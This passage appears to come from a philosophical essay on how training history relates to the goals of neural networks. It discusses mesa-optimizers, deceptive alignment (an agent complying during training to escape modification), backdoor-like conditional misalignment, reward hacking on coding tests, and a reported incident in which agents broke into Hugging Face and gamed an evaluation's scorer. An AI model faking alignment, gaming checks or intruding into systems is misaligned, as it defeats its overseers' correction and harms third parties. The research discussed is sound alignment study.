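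Identical objects can reasonably be said to have different functions if their histories differ. Of two identical metal discs, one may be a washer and the other a fake coin. Similarly, two agents with the same weights may have different functions if training selected one for getting a coin and the other for reaching a particular spot. It is much less reasonable to say that the first agent wants the coin and the second wants to reach the spot, if these wants are meant to explain what the agents do. Both agents choose every action in the same way, so any goal that explains the first agent's choices must also explain the second's. The argument from selection to goals implies that their goals differ, which is a good reason to reject it for any sense of "goal" that is meant to explain behaviour.

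### Historical and structural optimization

Abram Demski's essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimized". Something is *historically* optimized if a process, such as natural selection or a person's work, optimized it. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict many of its features by assuming it serves some purpose well. Swampman is only structurally optimized. We could predict the shape of his teeth by assuming they are for chewing, although nothing shaped them for that.

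A drawback of the structural view is that it gives meaning to patterns formed by chance. Gas atoms pass through so many arrangements, and the universe contains so much gas, that somewhere some of it will briefly spell out "1+1=2". The structural view counts this as a true statement of arithmetic, while the historical view treats it as meaningless. One might object that assuming a purpose predicts gas very badly in general. Demski replies that we have to be able to consider things individually, and that the assumption works very well for this patch of gas at this moment, though he is not sure that ignoring the context is right.

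The historical view has to deny that Swampman's thoughts are about anything, at least at first. It also risks a regress, since a language model was optimized by gradient descent, gradient descent by people, and people by evolution. Demski would accept either view. The historical view's conclusion about Swampman doesn't bother him much, because the case depends on a miracle that doesn't matter for AI safety. He also suggests that Swampman's own brain would soon begin to optimize his thoughts, as Shea's account implies, whereas the message in the gas falls apart immediately.

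James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the essay, proposes a view that avoids both problems. Swampman has a visual system that produces signals and other systems that use them to guide his behaviour, and Diacoumis thinks this organisation is enough for content, regardless of how it arose. The gas lacks this organisation, but a trained network has it, and so would a network that got the same weights by chance. Diacoumis admits that his view may leave it unclear which of several possible users of a signal determines its content, a question that historical theorists answer by looking at what happened during selection.

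Another reader points out that most randomly assembled people and textbooks would be full of nonsense, so whoever tells the thought experiment has selected the rare one that makes sense. Something similar happens in engineering. Someone who keeps drawing random weights for the three-weight network until one set works has chosen among actual alternatives, as Yamins and colleagues did among architectures, so the working set could have a function even on Justin Garson's theory.

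On the structural view, a network has whatever goal best predicts its behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, that goal is going right rather than getting the coin, which seems correct. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures depend heavily on how the person measuring has described the possible goals. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within an hour, and observing a quick victory does not tell us which. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random fits that goal as well as a mouse doing anything else. A measure can give this mouse a score of zero, but then it does not distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that isn't. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property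 of the system.

### Can functions do without history?

Some philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of functions without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder holds that a state represents prey if the system that produces the state regulates it, changing it whenever it doesn't match whether prey is present. Bence Nanay holds that certain states that guide action represent a thing's location or size if carrying that information would contribute to the animal's fitness.

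Hundertmark argues that all theories of this sort face a dilemma. They require parts of the brain to have certain dispositions, such as tending to correct an inaccurate signal. A part's behaviour depends on what surrounds it, so we have to ask whether the disposition depends on the animal's actual circumstances or on standard ones.

If content depends on actual circumstances, it disappears too easily. A person in a pitch-dark room can have a visual hallucination, but their visual system can't correct it, so on Schroeder's theory the hallucination would have no content. In a zoo where keepers control all breeding, an animal's behavior might have no effect on its fitness. On Nanay's theory, the animal's states would then represent nothing. Since he uses such states to distinguish actions from mere movements, the animal could not act. The same problem would arise for a network in a robot whose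 camera is covered.

The theory gives better answers if standard circumstances count instead. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, since it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which don't include the film. But a theorist then has to explain what makes conditions standard for a visual system. The system needs light and working eyes, muscles and nerves, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible explanation is that it evolved to work with these, which makes the theory depend on history again. For a network, the obvious standard conditions are inputs like those it was trained on, so they also depend on history.

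The second half of the dilemma is less secure than the first, because some standard conditions have nothing to do with design. Aluminium is a superconductor because of how it behaves at −271.95 °C, but water doesn't count as fragile just because it would shatter at that temperature. The disposition itself determines which conditions matter here. Hundertmark allows that someone might find a similar account for brains, but says its defenders have yet to provide one that also attributes thoughts to Swampman. He considers it more promising to base content on what *types* of state do, although that requires sorting states into types, which is usually done by their history.

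### What retraining would have produced

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by what would have happened in other circumstances, rather than by what happened in a system's past. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

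A mouse on an icy strip of three squares illustrates the definition. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap. The change has to stay in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A mouse that switches to choosing left passes the test. Moving the cheese secretly in a single trial would show nothing, since even a mouse that badly wants cheese would have no reason to choose differently.

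A network with fixed weights usually fails this test. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. They therefore deny that the thermostat is an agent by itself, but count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as one. They treat a frozen network and its training the same way.

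This turns a claim about training history into a claim about retraining. The two CoinRun teams produced identical agents through different training processes. If the coins had been elsewhere in enough of the levels, the first team's training would have produced an agent that went to the coins, while the second team's agent would still have gone to the wall. That difference is a property of each agent together with its training, so it doesn't imply that two identical networks have different goals.

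The definition also gives different verdicts from Butlin's about several other cases:

| System | An agent for Butlin? | For Kenton and colleagues, by itself? | Together with what produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room program, frozen after training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervised mimic, frozen | No | No | Only if this includes the program that supplied the labels |
| Frozen network with the same weights by chance | No | No | No |
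| Swampman, on his first day | No | Yes | Yes |

Swampman counts as an agent immediately because he would change his behaviour if someone told him that his actions had different effects. Whether the mimic counts depends on whether we include the process that produced its labels. If the box had been empty, the first program would have learned to pull the lever, and the mimic's labels would have changed to match. But if we treat the labels as fixed, nothing about the box could have affected the mimic.

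Kenton and colleagues can also separate an agent's ends from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting its choices to the ice, so it cares about its position only for the sake of the cheese. By the same test, touching the coin in CoinRun training is a means to reward. But they acknowledge that the results depend on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If the investigator leaves out reward, touching the coin becomes the end. The choice of variables can even change the number of agents. They treat an actor and a critic as two agents in a detailed model, since each has its own objective, but as one in a coarser model.

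A commenter on the researchers' online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, objects that most people think of an agent as a physical system, not as a system plus the process of its creation. The distinction matters in practice because a company releases only the network. Knowing that retraining would have produced a coin-seeker does not help predict the behavior of an agent that will go right wherever the coin is.

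Some networks, however, can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person in words that their actions now have different effects. The same is often true of a language model. Suppose a model that repairs programs usually tests its work with a certain command, and a user warns it that the command now deletes files. If the model responds by finding another way to test the program, it has adapted with its weights unchanged. By the standard Kenton and colleagues apply to people, such a model seems to be an agent by itself. An engineer can check this by varying the warning, without knowing anything about the model's training.

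## Mesa-objectives that differ from the training objective

A language model that finds another way to test a program after a user warns it about the usual command seems to be pursuing something it can reach by more than one route. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave alignment researchers a vocabulary for such networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and asked what happens when a network pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes between what a system is optimized for and what it optimizes for, which Hubinger and colleagues call its "purpose" and its "goal". Whether a trained network has a goal as well as a purpose depends on how it works inside.

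"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly by an objective represented explicitly within it. The training program is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective that guides its search is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The mesa-optimizer is the network itself running this kind of search, not a smaller agent inside it.

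Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, since it perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective because it does not perform any search.

A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not in every situation it may meet later. One reason to expect this is that pursuing a stand-in for the training objective can take less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain would not. Likewise, a network that values a convenient stand-in for reward can spend the computation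 it saves on better plans. Under gradient descent, the network may also learn to achieve the stand-in before it learns how the stand-in leads to reward, because that knowledge is useless until it can achieve the stand-in. These arguments are informal, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Four verdicts on one network

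In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards only the light. An agent that maximizes button presses will behave identically to one that maximizes light.

Suppose a network learns this task in many rooms, each with a button of a different colour. One part of the network finds the button and sets it as the target. Another part compares possible plans and picks the one that presses the target the most times. After training, engineers put the network in a room with the wiring reversed, where the lamp stays lit unless someone presses the button, so doing nothing would earn a perfect score. The network walks to the button and presses it as often as it can, which keeps the room dark.

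One verdict is that the network malfunctions. In training, a press led to reward only because light followed it, and the reward arrived with the light, ten seconds after the press. The network is therefore supposed to light the lamp, and it fails to. This gives the engineers a standard for complaint, but it puts the network in the same class as one that has simply broken down. When Shah and colleagues turned the picture upside down for their agent that visits coloured spheres, the agent lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. The button-presser, by contrast, keeps the room dark by competently doing what it learned to do.

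Someone who uses Papineau's test of specific functions could say instead that the network works just as training selected it to work, and that the fault is in the wiring. The target is supposed to get the network to the button, and it does. This verdict is also attractive for another of Shah and colleagues' agents, which moved around a grid collecting apples, which earned a reward, and avoiding monsters, which reduced its reward. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were nearly always present in its 25-step training episodes, so shields were useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps largely stopped collecting shields once the monsters had gone. The surroundings had indeed changed for the agent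 trained on short episodes, partly because it had destroyed the monsters itself.

Blaming the surroundings can excuse almost any failure outside training, because the conditions there always differ from training in some way. A defender of this verdict therefore has to say which differences count. Training also provided relevant information, since the agent had received rewards for eating apples and had never received one for a shield.

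A third possibility is that the network has a goal at odds with the function of the mechanism that formed it. Millikan calls conflicts of this kind cross-purposes, and contraception is a clear human case. The mechanisms that form people's desires exist because the desires they produced in the past helped people leave descendants. In a couple who would rather travel, these mechanisms may produce a desire not to have a child, and the derived function of that desire is to keep the couple from having one. When contraception works, the desire fulfills its function, but the mechanisms that produced it fail to contribute to reproduction. Some uses of contraception are not examples, since a couple who wait until they can feed their children may end up with more descendants. Hubinger and colleagues likewise mention the decision not to have children as a possible case of human goals departing from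 evolution's objective.

One part of the button-presser has the function of setting whatever target will get the lamp lit. Suppose that in the new room it sets the green button as the target. This target has the derived function of getting the green button pressed. When the network presses the button, it achieves its own goal but defeats the purpose of the target-setting part. Dennett's survival robot is in much the same position, since its own plans may endanger the sleeper it carries.

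One objection is that a derived function comes from the mechanism, so the target is also supposed to get the lamp lit, and it is unclear why pressing the button is the goal while lighting the lamp is only a further function. The best answer is that the planning part uses the target to compare plans by button presses. This answer doesn't work for every network, since some, like the CoinRun agents, may have no part that forms goals.

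Finally, one can deny that the network has any goal except the training objective. On a view like Butlin's, greater reward is the goal and pressing the button is a mistaken means to it, just as a chess player who sacrifices a queen has not acquired the goal of losing queens. But a player who sees that the sacrifice loses the game will stop making it. This network could detect the lamp going out a hundred times and still press the button, because nothing in it compares plans by how much light they produce. Calling light its goal therefore identifies only the standard it fails to meet.

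Cross-purposes is the most informative verdict for this network because it both predicts the pressing and explains why the pressing counts as a failure. But reaching that verdict requires knowing that the network plans by counting presses, which nobody could learn from the record of its rewards.

### A goal that survives by producing compliance

The button-presser's goal differed from its training objective by accident. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective knows the training objective and scores well on it to avoid being changed. This requires the mesa-optimizer to have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, to have some understanding of what training is selecting for, and to expect that the threat of modification will end.

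Their example takes place on a grid of nine squares, with the agent starting in the bottom left corner. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, as many times as possible over five episodes. Training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes but not later. If the agent goes to B in either of those two, training replaces its objective with reaching A, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in both, it can go to B in the remaining three. If only one episode followed training, going to A during training would gain it nothing, because it would reach B once either way. The example stipulates that the agent knows all this.

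Such an agent represents the training objective, A, only as a fact about its situation. Its descriptive (belief-like) states include information about A, but its directive (desire-like) states aim at its mesa-objective, B.

During training, the goal of reaching B never took the agent to B. It made the agent go to A, and training preserved the goal because of that, so on a selected-effects theory the goal's function is to make the agent go to A. On the simplest teleosemantic theory, the agent's goal would then be to reach A, and the agent would not be deceptive. This is a bad result for the theory because it would rule out deception by definition without making the agent any less likely to go to B in the third episode.

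Kingsbury's treatment of sweetness does better because it is based on which beliefs the agent combines with its goal. Here the agent combines its goal with the belief that going to B now would lead to modification. If it came to believe that training was over, it would go to B. This pattern makes sense only if the goal is about B. Millikan's theory still requires a history of success, which this goal lacks. If the agent learned earlier to reach many different places, and builds its goals from the same concepts each time, the explanation of those successes can give the goal its content, as it did for the network told to find a purple star. If the agent had no such past, then on a strict historical theory its goal would not be about B, however well that description predicted its moves.

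Training favoured having some goal that the agent could best pursue after training, together with the knowledge that makes compliance worthwhile, but it did not favour B over other such goals. An agent with a different goal of this kind, such as reaching the bottom right corner, would have gone to A just as reliably and earned just as much.

The deceptive goal resembles the leak in Boorse's gas hose, because both persist by avoiding correction. The leak disables whoever comes to repair it, while the goal earns full reward, so training does not correct it. On Shea's account, learning from that feedback gives the goal the function of producing compliance, whereas no learning process favours what the leak does. Hubinger and colleagues raise another possibility that matches the leak more closely, in which a mesa-optimizer exploits a flaw in its software to stop training from changing it at all.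 From then on, no selection takes place. Wright's formula would still imply that the goal has the function of preventing its own correction. Theories that require selection would give it no new function, even though the agent would still have the goal.

When the deceptive agent goes to B in the third episode, it stops doing what training selected it to do. It is much harder to attribute this to a change in the surroundings, since corner A has not moved. The only change is that the weights no longer update. The agent's training record would show the same moves and rewards as the record of an agent that actually wanted A.

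### Whether selection guarantees alignment

The argument from selection to goals can still seem to support the prediction that enough training will produce a network with the right goal. If training selects for low loss, and a system's goal is whatever it was selected for, then a trained network will pursue only low loss.

Suppose the claim about training is true, despite the difficulty with effects that occur together. The claim about goals is most plausible if "goal" means what the network is supposed to do. In that sense, a network can have a goal and still pursue something else, just as many sperm cells never fertilise an egg even though that is their function. The two claims together imply only that such a network is failing by the standard set by its training history.

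If "goal" means what drives the network's choices, the prediction does follow. But the claim that a system's goal is what it was selected for is then a claim about mechanism, and it is false of people, who were selected for reproduction but use contraception. The argument is persuasive only if "goal" means what the network was selected for in the premise and what drives its choices in the conclusion.

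It is still reasonable to make the weaker prediction that a network will tend to do things that lower the loss in conditions like those of its training. Engineers could try to strengthen this prediction by widening those conditions until only the training objective fits. Hubinger and colleagues explain why this is difficult. For every objective that training could reach more easily than the intended one, training must include a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour. If shorter objectives are easier to reach, an objective that takes 20 bits to write down has about a million shorter rivals, and one that takes 30 bits has about a billion. A well-chosen situation may eliminate many rivals, so engineers wouldn't need a billion situations. But however many they used, a deceptive agent that recognised them as training would behave correctly in all of them.

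A network's selection history also doesn't settle whether it has a mesa-objective at all. Imagine a second network in the button rooms that never compares plans. It follows a few rules, such as turning towards the button, walking forward, and pressing the button on reaching it. In open rooms it lights the lamp as often as the planner does, and training kept both networks because they lit it. If someone puts a wall across the room with a gap at one end, the planner goes through the gap and the rule-follower walks into the wall. Both networks have the same selected function, but only the planner is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about plants and people. Selection for reproduction produced both, but only people make plans. A researcher could tell the two networks apart by studying the weights in a complete training record, but the evidence would then come from the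 networks' structure and not from what training selected them for.

Shah and colleagues avoid the question of whether a model represents a goal by defining goals through behaviour. In their terms, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters in a sum before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering. It may just as well have been repeating the form of the examples, and the definition isn't meant to decide between these explanations.

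### Same answers, different instructions

The training objective alone does not settle what a network learns to do. Experiments published in 2025 show that a single added sentence can make two networks behave differently after training, even when both are trained towards the same answers with the same loss.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose correct answers they had rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. In another run, they kept the same problems and answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. Tested on 100 unrelated prompts without the instruction, this model almost never used Spanish, though it still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals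 instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

They also trained a model on answers half in Spanish and half in French. Without instructions, it then answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish half carried the instruction about Spanish and the French half carried none, the model reliably answered in French.

A network with two weights shows how this could happen. Let its output be $d + p\,i$, where $i$ is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $d$ is the default tendency to use Spanish, and $p$ is the extra tendency that the instruction produces. Before training, $d$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.9, because the model already follows instructions quite well. The correct output is always 1.

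| | $d$ after training | $p$ after training | Output when tested without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the instruction | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Trained with the instruction | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without the instruction, only $d$ can reduce the error, so it rises to 1. With the instruction, the output starts at 0.9, and training splits the small remaining correction between the two weights. Both networks end training with zero loss. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the answers less surprising and so leaves less for training to change.

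Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found partial support for this in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on data that taught both something useful and something unwanted. In one case, every training answer was code written only to pass the one visible test, and they added instructions that asked for this kind of cheating. The resulting model cheated less on ordinary requests than one trained without the instructions, and with two of the four instructions it solved more problems than it had before training on the faulty code. Across several such tasks, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The coding model doesn't fit this pattern, because the instructions reduced its cheating even though none of them had made it cheat before training. Small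 changes in wording also affected the results in ways that nobody has explained.

An unwanted tendency that seems to have gone may return when the prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary data mixed with 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without a protective instruction claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When this instruction was left out at test time, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Telling the models *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the claim back quite often.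 With another protective instruction, only wording very close to the original brought it back.

These experiments refute the idea that one can infer what a network will pursue from its training answers and loss function alone. They don't refute a historical theory of functions. The instruction was part of the training environment, so a selected-effects theorist can say that one history favoured speaking Spanish by default and the other favoured speaking it when told to. The experiments used fine-tuning on fixed answers, and Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work.

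Removing an instruction from training prompts can do harm even when every final answer the model trains on is good. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They kept only the 146 solutions that did not cheat and trained models on them without that prompt. These models cheated more than models trained on the same solutions with the prompt still in place. The solutions included the model's written reasoning, and about a third of it stated an intention to pass the tests, even though the final code was honest.

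Turner takes this as evidence that training strengthens the thinking behind an answer along with the answer. A reader of the post replied that gradient descent will make the same words more likely by whatever change is easiest, which need not strengthen the computation that originally produced them. The team agreed that training on the code without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. The effect also depended on the starting model, as training raised GPT-4o's rate of cheating but lowered that of GPT-4.1, which had initially cheated a lot.

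### Motives that earn the same reward

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied selection directly to motives in what they call the behavioral selection model. They treat an AI's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, each of which gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it causes. Training can reinforce very different motives equally. An AI might behave as its trainers want because it seeks reward, because compliance serves some long-term aim, or because a mix of drives happens to produce rewarded behaviour. Selection can eliminate motives that reduce reward in training, but determining which of the rest a network has also requires considering which ones it is likely to develop in the first place.

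*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, emphasises that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motives behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important possibility, which is that an AI may change its motives after thinking about them. People do this too, and some of the desires that conflict most sharply with reproduction come from such reflection.

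In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Investigators had to reconstruct a motive from the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get its scoring program to accept the cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive the investigators reconstructed was to understand how the scoring program worked.

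A high evaluation score is close to what training rewards, but it is not itself a training reward, so an agent's pursuit of it does not establish that the agent pursues its training objective. Agents might value reward as such, have learned to satisfy whatever program checks their work, or need a good score for some further end. Each of these motives would have led to reward in training whenever a program checked the work. The investigators therefore had to look at the agents' conduct and reasoning, which are also imperfect evidence. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.
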